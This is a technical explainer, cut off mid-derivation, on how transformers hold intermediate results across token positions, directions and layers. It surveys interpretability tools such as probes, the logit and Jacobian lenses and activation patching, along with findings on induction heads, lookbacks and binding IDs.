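# How transformers organise intermediate computation across token positions, channels and layers

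## Where a transformer can hold an intermediate result

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on later versions, which predict the next token in the sequence.

A transformer can answer questions that take more than one step. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model continued with "8". A person would first work out that the animal is a spider. If the model also takes this step, "spider" is an intermediate result, which is a value that the model computes on the way to an answer and that appears in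 neither the input nor the output.

A model that writes a chain of thought before its answer can write down an intermediate result such as "spider" and read it again later. A model that answers immediately can hold that result only in its activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes the prompt. The architecture determines which of those activations could carry it.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

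A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In DeepSeek V3, a large language model, the vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Each place in the input sequence is a token position. The spider prompt has eleven words, so it has eleven token positions if each word is one token.

An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of 7,168 numbers in DeepSeek V3. The network then applies a series of layers, 61 in this model, and every token position has its own vector at every layer. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) works on each position alone. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at a position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the spider prompt, the vector at "is" must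 give a high score for "8".

Neither part of a layer overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, the vectors $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ are

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

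The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. It applies at every layer, so the vector at any layer is the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added at that position.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) based their account of the transformer on this sum. They call the vector at one position, which each layer reads from and adds to, the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own. Layers read from it through one matrix and write to it through another, so distant layers can communicate directly. If layer 5 writes through a matrix $W_O$ and layer 40 reads through a matrix $W_I$, the product $W_I W_O$ gives the strength of the connection between them, whatever the layers in between are doing. What a layer has written stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.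 Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such cancellation. Some neurons, the individual units inside feed-forward blocks, had output weights that pointed almost opposite to their input weights, so they would remove whatever they detect from the stream.

The additive structure follows from the equations and holds for a model of any size. The cancelling neurons are weaker evidence, since the detailed analysis in that work covered only small models with one or two layers and no feed-forward blocks. The additive structure is enough to show that a layer computing "spider" can leave it in the residual stream for any number of layers, where it takes up room but needs no further computation.

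### Attention, the feed-forward block and the cache

Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, 8 per layer in the original transformer and 128 in DeepSeek V3. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for that position. Vaswani and colleagues write the computation, for all positions at once, as

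$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Take the position "is". The head forms the dot product of the query at "is" with the key at each position, which is large where the two vectors match. It divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, because dot products of long vectors tend to be large and would otherwise push nearly all the weight onto one position. The softmax function turns the results into positive weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values with these weights, and a further matrix writes the average into the residual stream at "is".

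Queries and keys determine which positions a head reads from, and values determine what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two choices are separable. Suppose the vector at "webs" already contains "spider". A head at "is" whose query matches the keys of positions containing an animal could copy "spider" to "is", and the same head would copy "bee" in another sentence. A head's output is a weighted average of values, so a head that spreads its weight over many positions returns a blend of them, which is one reason to have many heads.

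In a language model, a causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Before the softmax, the network sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights zero. Translation models also have an encoder, whose positions can read in both directions. Most current language models have no encoder, so they are called "decoder-only".

The feed-forward block then applies the same function to each position separately:

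$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2.$$

The matrix $W_1$ maps the vector to a longer one (from 512 to 2,048 numbers in the original model), the nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each number, and $W_2$ maps the result back. Barez and colleagues say that models often use these blocks to transform features and retrieve facts, such as how many legs a spider has. DeepSeek V3 replaces the single block with 256 smaller ones, called experts, in all but its first three layers. It uses eight of them for each token, plus one that is always on. This changes which weights compute the update but not the routes between positions and layers.

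Because the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier positions, the keys and values at "webs" stay the same however the sentence continues. The model can therefore compute them once and store them in the key-value cache, which is the only way later positions read earlier ones. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, give the example of Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers and 8 sets of keys and values per layer. Its prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to the 100 tokens before it, each carrying a vector of 128 numbers.

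### The grid of positions and layers

A grid can represent this computation, with a column for each token position and a row for each layer. Each cell is a site, where a researcher can read or replace an activation. The table shows part of the grid for the spider prompt and marks what can influence the site at "webs", layer 3.

| | animal | that | spins | webs | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | | | | | |
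| Layer 3 | | | | the site | |
| Layer 2 | direct | direct | direct | direct | |
| Layer 1 | indirect | indirect | indirect | indirect | |

A site receives information directly from its own position and earlier ones at the layer below, and indirectly from those positions at all lower layers. Information never moves to a lower layer or an earlier position.

This means that only the last two columns of the grid, "webs" and "is", can hold a "spider" based on the full description. The vector at "animal" cannot reflect the words "spins webs", which come later, so the model can represent an animal there but has no grounds for choosing a spider. At "spins" the model can guess. At "webs" it has all the information it needs, including the earlier word "legs", and could in principle work out the 8 before it reads "is".

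The layer at which a result is computed also limits where the model can use it. Suppose the model identifies the spider at "webs" in layer 40. At "is", layers 41 and above can fetch that result, but layer 10 cannot, even though "is" comes later in the sentence. If the weights that turn an animal into its number of legs are in layer 10, the model can't apply them to the result there. A result from a high layer can reach the lower layers only if the model emits a token, which then enters the lowest layer at a new position. The token carries little information, because it is one choice among 128,000, or about 17 bits, whereas the vector that produced it has 7,168 numbers.

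A forward pass (one run of the network over its input) therefore has a fixed number of serial steps. Every link in the grid that carries information to a new site goes up one layer, so a chain of dependent computations can't have more links than there are layers. DeepSeek V3 has 61 layers with two parts each, so it runs 122 parts in sequence whether the prompt has ten tokens or a hundred thousand. A longer prompt adds columns and total work, but the added columns operate in parallel.

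Recurrent networks, which transformers displaced, keep a running state that summarises everything read so far. They update it with each new token, so the update for token 1,000 has to wait for the 999 before it. Vaswani and colleagues compared the two designs for an input of length $n$. A recurrent layer needs a number of sequential operations proportional to $n$, while a self-attention layer needs a constant number. Information from the first token passes through up to $n$ steps to reach the last one in a recurrent layer, compared with a constant number in self-attention. However, the total work in self-attention grows with the square of $n$. Training speed was a main reason for the transformer's design, which also gave it a fixed depth. Theorists have since used that bound to derive results about what such a network can compute.

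### Coordinates, directions and superposition

A site can be divided further. Its vector has thousands of numbers, and the intermediate result "spider" would share it with information about the current word, its grammatical role and much else. A channel is a part of the residual stream that carries one kind of information, and the term has two senses.

In the narrow sense, a channel is a single coordinate, such as the 1,200th of the 7,168 numbers. In the broad sense, it is a direction (a fixed pattern across all the coordinates) or a subspace spanned by several directions. A component reads a direction by taking the vector's dot product with it, and writes to it by adding a multiple of it to the vector. For example, reading the two-coordinate vector (3, 4) along the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, although neither coordinate is 5.

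Elhage and colleagues argue that directions are the natural unit in the residual stream. Multiplying every matrix that writes to the stream by a rotation $R$, and every matrix that reads from it by $R^{-1}$, would turn each product $W_I W_O$ into $W_I R^{-1} R W_O$, which is the same as before. The model would behave identically even though the values in individual coordinates would change, so they say the stream has no privileged basis. The argument fails inside a feed-forward block because the function $\sigma$ acts on each number separately, so a single coordinate there can have a meaning of its own. Even in the residual stream, the argument covers only what the architecture requires, and training could still leave some coordinates unlike the others.

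A space of 7,168 dimensions has room for at most 7,168 directions at exact right angles to each other. The superposition hypothesis holds that models represent many more features than this by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. A feature here is a direction or other structure that stands for one concept. Two random directions in 7,168 dimensions have a typical overlap of about 1/√7,168, or 1.2 per cent, so reading one feature picks up only a little of another. If 25 other features of equal strength are active at a site, their random overlaps add up to about 6 per cent of the signal. Thousands of active features would obscure the signal, so superposition depends on few features being active at once. Elhage and colleagues also saw reason to expect pressure towards superposition, because halfway up a 50-layer model the feed-forward blocks below have about 100 times as many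 neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. Its main support is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, but that can happen even when features do not outnumber neurons.

### The size of the store

DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers, with about 7,000 numbers per position at each layer. A 100-token prompt therefore produces about 60 × 7,000 × 100 = 42 million numbers in the residual stream (43.7 million with the exact figures). The eleven tokens of the spider prompt produce 4.8 million, spread over 671 sites. The 100 tokens themselves contain at most 1,700 bits of information.

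The figure overstates the amount of independent storage. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so neighbouring rows of the grid largely repeat each other. Later positions also have access to much less than the full vector. DeepSeek V3 compresses the keys and values of all 128 heads at a site into 512 numbers and adds 64 for a key that encodes word order. This gives 576 numbers per site instead of 7,168, or 3.5 million for the whole 100-token prompt. A single word like "spider" would still fit into this store many times over, so only experiments can narrow down where the model puts it.

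### Four ways to look

Researchers rely on four basic tools, two for reading activations and two for changing them.

A probe is a simple model, often a single linear formula, that researchers train to predict a chosen property from the activations at a site. For example, researchers could collect activations from hundreds of prompts that describe different animals and train a probe to name the animal. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, the site contains this information in a form that a simple formula can extract, though the transformer may not use it.

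The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own unembedding matrix to the vector at a middle layer, as if the network ended there, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. If "spider" tops the list at the token "webs" in layer 35, the vector there already points towards "spider". *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) applies the lens to DeepSeek V3 across layers and positions to map the top-scoring tokens at each. The method is less reliable in early layers, whose vectors may have a different format from the final layer's. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) of Gurnee and colleagues corrects for this by using the average effect of a layer's activations on present and later outputs.

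In an ablation experiment, researchers remove part of a model's internal activity and measure how the output changes. They set an activation to zero, replace it with its average over many prompts, or subtract only its component along one direction. If the model then stops answering "8" but keeps its other abilities, the removed part was necessary for that answer. If nothing changes, the conclusion is less clear, because the model may have used a second copy stored elsewhere.

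Activation patching replaces activations from one run with those from another. For example, the answer to "The number of legs on the animal that makes honey is" is 6. A researcher can copy the layer 35 vector at "honey" into the spider run at "webs" in the same layer. If the answer changes from 8 to 6, that site carries enough information to change the answer. Patching the whole vector also transfers everything else it encodes besides the animal, so a more precise version swaps only a chosen direction. Gurnee and colleagues did this when they swapped "spider" for "ant", and the model answered 6.

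### Three views and five questions

The model might have learned a direct association from "legs" and "webs" to "8" without ever representing "spider". If it does represent the animal, there are three views of where to look.

One view is that models store intermediate results at particular token positions. "Spider" would be stored at "webs", where the description is complete, and attention would copy it to "is". A second view is that models store intermediate results as directions in the residual stream. Many layers and positions would share one direction for "spider", and any component able to read that direction could use the value at any of them. A third view is that layers correspond to steps of the computation. Lower layers would identify the animal, higher layers would look up its legs, and "spider" would be present in the layers between.

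These can all be partly true. A model could write "spider" along a shared direction, at the position "webs", between layers 20 and 40. The views still lead to different expectations on five questions:

- If a probe or a lens finds "spider" at a site, does the model use the value at that site, or is it a by-product or a spare copy?
- Does the model keep a running state that it hands on from token to token, or does each position rebuild what it needs from the earlier ones?
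- What does direct access to every earlier position allow a transformer to compute, and what does it cost compared with a recurrent network?
- Does a position prepare results for tokens still to come, for example by working out the number of legs at "webs", before the sentence reaches "is"?
- Do extra token positions add computation? Filler tokens, such as a row of dots between question and answer, have no content relevant to the task. They make the grid wider without making it deeper, and whether a model gains anything from that depends on what it can do with more columns and the same number of rows.

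## The view that results are stored at particular token positions

If a model keeps "spider" at "webs" until attention copies it to "is", its context works like computer memory, with each token position as a cell and attention finding the right cell and reading it. The model then has to write each result where later heads can reach it, and mark it so that the right head finds it.

### Induction heads

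The simplest circuit that does both is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in models with two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. It continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a text contains "Marie Curie", with one token per word, and "Marie" appears again later. The circuit predicts "Curie" in two steps.

First, a previous-token head in a lower layer attends from every position to the one before it and writes information about that token into the residual stream. The vector at "Curie" now records that the previous token was "Marie". Then the induction head, in a higher layer, forms a query at the second "Marie" that matches the keys of positions following a "Marie", so it attends to "Curie" and raises the score of "Curie" as the next token. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers because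 "Curie" and the second "Marie" initially share no information that a query and a key could match on. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) points out that the circuit can also continue patterns unlike any in the training data, because the match depends only on the repetition.

Researchers find these heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) defines the induction score as the average attention weight that a head puts, from each token in the second copy, on the token that followed it in the first copy. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small open models, against about 0.01 for a random head. Removing the best head from the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70m changed its result on a copying test by 1.41. Removing the feed-forward block in the same layer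 changed it by 2.16, so copying depends on more than attention retrieving the token.

Larger models also have induction heads that work on whole words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes concept induction heads, which attend to the last token of a multi-token word and copy the word as a unit. When the researchers removed the ordinary, token-level induction heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied verbatim. These results make sense only if the last token of a word holds the meaning of the whole word, a meaning that none of its tokens has alone.

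### The lookback mechanism

An induction head fetches a token of the input. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general circuit, called a lookback, that can also fetch values the model has computed. It starts with a source reference, a piece of information at some token, such as "second character". Attention copies this reference to two places. One copy, the address, goes to the position that holds the payload, which is the content the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the later position where the model needs the payload. A head at that position forms a query from the pointer, matches it to a key formed from the address, and brings the payload forward. The two copies don't have to be identical, as long as their dot product is large after the head's query and key matrices have transformed them.

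An induction head needs only one such copy because the repeated token supplies the query. A lookback makes two copies of the reference, so it can connect positions that have no tokens in common.

The experiments use short stories about characters' beliefs. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model first gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, a tag that marks it as the first or second of its kind, regardless of its name. The table traces the question about Carla's cup through the 80 layers of Llama 3 70B.

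| Layers | Token position | What the position holds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 34 | "Carla" and "cup" in the story | "second character" and "second object" |
| 33 to 38 | "coffee" | the same two tags as an address, with "second drink" as the payload |
| by 34 | final token | the same two tags as a pointer |
| 34 to 52 | final token | "second drink" |
| from 56 | final token | "coffee" |

The trace contains two lookbacks. One matches the tags for Carla and the cup and returns "second drink". The other, between layers 52 and 56, uses "second drink" as a pointer and returns the word "coffee". A plausible reason for the two steps is that the model processes the story before the question, when nothing yet indicates which contents will be needed. Labelling the contents lets the model leave them where they are until a question requires one of them.

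Prakash and colleagues tested each row by activation patching, on 80 pairs of stories per experiment. In one experiment, the second story introduces Carla and her cup first and uses new drinks, so the right answer is "tea", the first drink. They copied the final token's vector from the run on this story into the run on the original. When they patched at layer 56 or later, the model output "tea" in all 80 cases, so the position already held the word. Between layers 34 and 52, the same patch made the model output "beer", which is the right answer to neither story. This is consistent with a lookback, in which the vector holds "first drink", because the first drink in the original story is beer. The result would be hard to explain if the model passed the word itself along.

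Another experiment changed the tags at the names and containers in layers 20 to 34. The answer switched to the other drink when the vectors at the drinks were held fixed, and stayed the same when they were not. This fits the claim that the address and pointer are copied from one source, because a change at the source then changes both and they still match.

The same logic explains a gap in the patching results for stories that include a sentence about who can see whom. When the researchers patched only that sentence, the answer changed up to layer 23. When they patched only the question and answer tokens, it changed from layer 31. In the layers between, it changed only when they patched both, apparently because a pointer from one story doesn't match an address from the other. Prakash and colleagues think this third lookback carries the ordering ID of the character being watched, but stories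 with only two characters aren't enough to confirm this.

They found the same mechanism in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B. These models answer 88 to 96 per cent of such questions correctly when the characters can't see each other. The experiments used only stories that the model got right, so the lookback describes how models succeed at the task. Many smaller models fail it, and Llama 3 8B answers only about a third of the questions correctly.

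### Binding IDs and their revisions

The ordering IDs have a predecessor. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, asked how a model that reads about Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand keeps the right person with the right country. They proposed that it adds a shared tag, a binding ID, to both members of a pair. For the pair with number $k$, the activations at the entity $e$ and the attribute $a$ are

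$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

Here $f$ represents the word and $b$ the tag. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the attribute with Bob's tag.

If tags are vectors that the model adds, a researcher can swap them by arithmetic. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$ in LLaMA 30B by averaging over 500 samples, so that the names and countries cancelled out. They then added it at the first country and subtracted it at the second. The share of answers that matched the original text fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent, because the model now paired Alice with Thailand. Swapping the people's tags instead had the same effect. Swapping both the people's and the countries' tags brought accuracy back to at least 97 per cent, and random vectors of the same length had no effect.

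They also changed the model's position encodings so that the two people, or the two countries, gradually moved past each other in the sequence. The answers hardly changed. The network therefore retrieves this kind of stored information using a label it computed earlier, and a token's position in the sequence is not enough to find it.

The tags partly carry over between tasks. With three pairs, guessing would get 33 per cent of the capital questions right. The model got 88 per cent right with tags estimated on that task, 80 per cent with tags from a task about fruits and 47 per cent with tags from short biographies. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model uses another mechanism, "direct binding", so it uses the tags in many tasks but not all.

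Two or three pairs are an easy test. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, went up to 20 and found that a tag for the place in the order no longer suffices. One of their prompts states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. They patched in the vector at the final token from a second prompt, which asks what Ann loves, and in which Ann comes second and loves pie. The answer then reveals what the vector contains:

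- "jam", the second item of the first prompt, if it contains a place in the order (the positional mechanism)
- "ale", if it contains the name Ann (the lexical mechanism)
- "pie", if it points directly at the answer (the reflexive mechanism)

All three mechanisms occur. The positional mechanism dominates for the first and last pairs, but in the middle of the list it explains only about 20 per cent of the answers, and many of the rest go to neighbours of the correct pair. The other two mechanisms contribute there. The reflexive mechanism is needed for questions such as "Who loves tea?". "Tim" comes before "tea", so the causal mask prevents the vector at "Tim" from containing information about "tea", and a head can't find the name by matching on the drink.

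Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score $Y_i$ of the item in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

The indices $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. The positional term is a bell curve that is widest towards the middle of the list, and each of the other terms affects only one group. The formula's predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to the output probabilities of a small Gemma model, where 1 means identical. The positional mechanism alone, without the bell curve, scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 of a uniform guess. The mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It changes what the pointer contains but not the general view, because the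 model still retrieves its answer from an earlier position in each case.

Tags and pointers should show up in the queries and keys of particular heads, and two studies tested this. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) recovered separate subspaces for the order of a pair and for its words. In these subspaces, the queries and keys for the same pair line up. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used a harder task. Box R contains a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy. The prompt then says to swap the contents of R and S and asks what is in R.

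Gemma 2 9B retrieves the answer "sock" directly from the position where the word first appears. The model redirects the pointer and leaves the stored pairs unchanged. With only 38 of its 672 attention heads intact, it still chose the right object 89 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for random sets of 38 heads. Oh and Demberg then copied only the attention weights of one group of these heads from a run in which the answer was elsewhere in the prompt. The score of the object at that other position rose by 6.79, while the score of an object found only in the other run rose by 0.26, so these heads determine where the model reads and have little influence on the content it retrieves.

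Shifting the tag in these heads' queries moved their attention to the other pair in 47 per cent of cases. When Oh and Demberg also shifted the keys to match, the figure fell to 12 per cent, close to the 6 per cent for a random shift, as expected if the heads match tags in queries with tags in keys. In two Llama models, however, changing the queries had almost no effect, and the two shifts did not cancel. The models seem to share the overall strategy, but a simple match between query and key describes Gemma 2 9B much better than it describes Llama.

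The existence of tags does not by itself show that a network fetches results by attention. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall", with arbitrary tokens in place of the words. Exchanging the tags reversed a transformer's answers every time. It did the same in a multi-layer perceptron, which had no attention and received the whole sequence as one long vector, so there were no separate streams to fetch from. The effect depended on varied training data. With a vocabulary of only five tokens, the exchange worked 23 per cent of the time. Networks of different kinds evidently learn tags when they have to keep pairs apart. The case for addressable memory therefore depends on experiments that show the routing itself,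 such as the copied attention weights in Gemma and the answer "beer" in Llama.

### Facts gathered at the last token of a subject

Unlike the pairs in these tasks, which come from the prompt, facts such as a building's location come from the weights. Research on how models recall such facts gave an early reason to think that particular positions matter. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the subject's embeddings so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", then restored the original activations one site at a time.

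Restoring the activations at either of two groups of sites recovered the answer. One group was at the final token in high layers, as it had to be, because the model predicts the next word there. The other was at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where most of the effect came from the feed-forward blocks. Meng and colleagues then edited facts by changing the weights of one such block, although researchers have since disputed whether locating a fact this way shows where to edit it.

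In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked attention between chosen positions, a few layers at a time, to work out the order of the steps in recalling a fact. First, feed-forward blocks in the lower layers add many attributes of the subject, most of them irrelevant to the prompt, to the vector at the subject's last token. The prompt's final token then receives information about the relation, for example that the question concerns a location. In higher layers, attention heads at the final token extract the matching attribute from the subject.

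The causal mask helps explain why a model would store information about a named subject at the last token of the name, since that is the first token that can reflect the whole name. By the same reasoning, "webs" is the natural place for "spider" because it completes the description. But a model may well have stored the Space Needle's attributes under that name during training, whereas it must first identify the spider from a description. These two studies concern names, and their models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, are small by current standards.

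### Summaries at commas and full stops

Models also store information at tokens that don't name anything. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) studied how models represent positive and negative feeling. In one task, the prompt describes two people, such as John, who hates parties, and Mark, who loves them. It then mentions an invitation to a gala, and the model has to complete "John feels very". The paper measures the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right word ("nervous") minus its score for the wrong one ("excited").

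In Pythia-2.8b, the heads that matter most for this task attend mainly to the comma after "John hates parties" and less to the words before it. This is weak evidence that the comma stores information, since heads often attend to such tokens when they have no relevant information to retrieve (an attention sink). Tigges and colleagues therefore replaced the values that heads read at the commas with values from a version of the story with the opposite feelings. They froze the attention patterns, so every head kept its attention weights from the original run. Otherwise the model could have stopped attending to the altered commas, and the experiment would have missed the information stored there.

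Replacing the values of the whole phrases, including their commas, reduced the logit difference by 75 per cent. Replacing only the commas reduced it by 37 per cent, about as much as replacing all the words before them (38 per cent). Because attention was frozen, the model couldn't redirect it to compensate for the damage, so these figures may overstate how much the model normally depends on the commas.

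The effect of punctuation relative to the words grows with distance. Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant text after each statement of preference. They then divided the change in logit difference from patching the full stops by the change from patching the phrases before them. The ratio was 0.29 with no inserted text, 0.63 with 10 irrelevant tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. At a ratio of 1, the full stops matter as much as the phrases. The ratio can rise because the phrases lose influence, even if the full stops gain none. The model therefore relies relatively more on the summary as the text gets longer, as one would expect if the summary serves as a memory, but the longest insertion was only 22 tokens.

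Tigges and colleagues found a similar result in real film reviews. They took reviews that had at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly. When they removed the direction that represents sentiment from every token, accuracy fell from 100 to 62 per cent. Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half as much.

An encoder trained to compress text suggests why punctuation suits this purpose. In *NUGGET*, Qin and Van Durme (2023) trained the encoder to represent a document by the vectors of a small share of its tokens, from which a decoder had to reconstruct or translate the text. The encoder mostly chose commas, full stops and conjunctions, and each of them represented mainly the text just before it. With vectors for only one token in ten, the decoder could reproduce the original almost word for word. Frequency doesn't explain the choice of tokens,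 since "the" made up 5.2 per cent of the text but only 0.7 per cent of the chosen tokens. The results show that the end of a clause is a good place to store a summary. Ordinary language models don't have to compress text in this way, and the evidence that they also store summaries there comes from the patching experiments.

### Register tokens in a tree-searching transformer

A transformer can also store partial results at positions unrelated to their content, unlike a comma that summarises the phrase it belongs to. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) found this in a six-layer transformer trained to find paths through trees, described in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*. The prompt lists a tree's connections in random order and names a goal and the root, and the network has to write out the path from the root to the goal.

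Every node has only one parent, so the simplest method is to start at the goal and climb. In the first layer, attention copies each parent node to the position of its child. At the final position, each later layer looks up the current node among the children and copies its parent. This chain of write-then-fetch steps, like that of an induction head, climbs one level per layer, so a six-layer model can climb about five levels.

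For goals further from the root, the network also traces paths up the tree from other nodes. It does this in parallel, at positions whose own tokens no longer matter for the task. The final position then retrieves these partial paths and joins them to its own. Brinkmann and colleagues call the positions that store the partial paths register tokens, after the registers in which a processor keeps values it is working on.

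This is the closest case here to working memory, because the network computes something at one position only so that another position can use it. But the network is tiny and learned a single task with a fixed format, which made it easy to reserve positions for particular purposes. This case doesn't settle whether a large language model can do something similar at filler tokens.

### Tidy tasks and natural text

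Most of this evidence comes from prompts that name a few people or boxes in a fixed pattern, with one token per object. Activation patching works best when two prompts match token by token, so researchers write templates in which they know where each item is. A skeptic could argue that the templates create the neat storage sites, and that ordinary text, where a topic spreads over many sentences, would not show such orderly storage. Oh and Demberg concede part of this. Their prompts name boxes with single letters and mostly involve one swap, and they say that natural discourse may use mechanisms their task doesn't reveal.

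To go beyond the templates, Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the pairs, up to 500 tokens at a time. The three mechanisms changed little as the prompt grew to ten times its original length. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first pair, and the lexical mechanism weakened too. They suggest this could explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts. However, their filler contains nothing to keep track of, so the test adds length without much of the clutter of real prose.

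Prakash and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on BigToM, a set of more varied stories about beliefs. In Llama 3 70B, the final token held a pointer in layers 33 to 51 and the answer from layer 59. The position was the same as in the simple stories and the layers were nearly the same, but the pointer occupied a different subspace of the vector. This counts against the idea that each kind of content has one shared direction.

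The objection is weakest against the summaries at punctuation, which researchers found in real reviews and which do not depend on names. It is stronger against the tags, because a label such as "second character" is useful when a text contains a short list of similar items, and nobody has shown that models label the contents of an essay this way. The objection also applies to results like "spider", which does not appear in the prompt. The drinks, boxes and tree nodes in these experiments were all in the input, so the researchers knew what to look for and where. For "spider", they would have to find the value before they could say which position holds it.

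## The view that results are stored in directions shared across the network

A researcher with a direction for "spider" could check every site in the grid for it without knowing in advance which position or layer to look at. Gurnee and colleagues developed a method that supplies such directions. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they argue that models keep many intermediate results in a common format that many components write and read. If they are right, the position of a result matters less, because any component that reads the "spider" direction could use the result whether it is at "webs", at "is" or at both.

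### Why components would share a format

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, gives a reason to expect a shared format. Models gather facts about a subject at the last token of its name, so in the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" they look up "basketball" at "Jordan". Later text might ask for the sport or mention a stadium, and the names of many other players should also lead to "basketball". If ten circuits produce the concept and ten use it, a private encoding for each pair would require a hundred links. A single shared direction would require twenty, because each circuit would connect only to that direction. The reviewer compares this to software modules that communicate through a clear interface.

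The argument doesn't apply when only one circuit ever produces a concept and only one other circuit reads it, because nothing then pushes the two towards the common direction. It also doesn't explain why the common direction should be related to the model's output vocabulary. The reviewer guesses that the circuits need to share some direction, and that training pulls them towards the one that makes the model output the concept's word, because that direction recurs across prompts while others cancel out.

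### Deriving the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) turns this guess into a measurement. Suppose a researcher adds a tiny vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries it to later positions. If $\delta$ is small enough, the resulting change in the final layer at position $t'$ is proportional to it:

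$$\delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta .$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in coordinate $i$ of the final vector per unit change in coordinate $j$ of the earlier one. Multiplying the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives the change in each token's score.

The Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the general meaning of a direction with the use that this prompt makes of it. In the spider prompt, a little more "spider" should raise the score of "8", because the prompt asks about legs. In a prompt about silk or phobias it would raise other words. Across many prompts these particular effects differ, but "spider" keeps making the model a little more likely to say "spider" at some point. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the Jacobian over source positions, over the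 same and all later target positions, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each that resemble training text:

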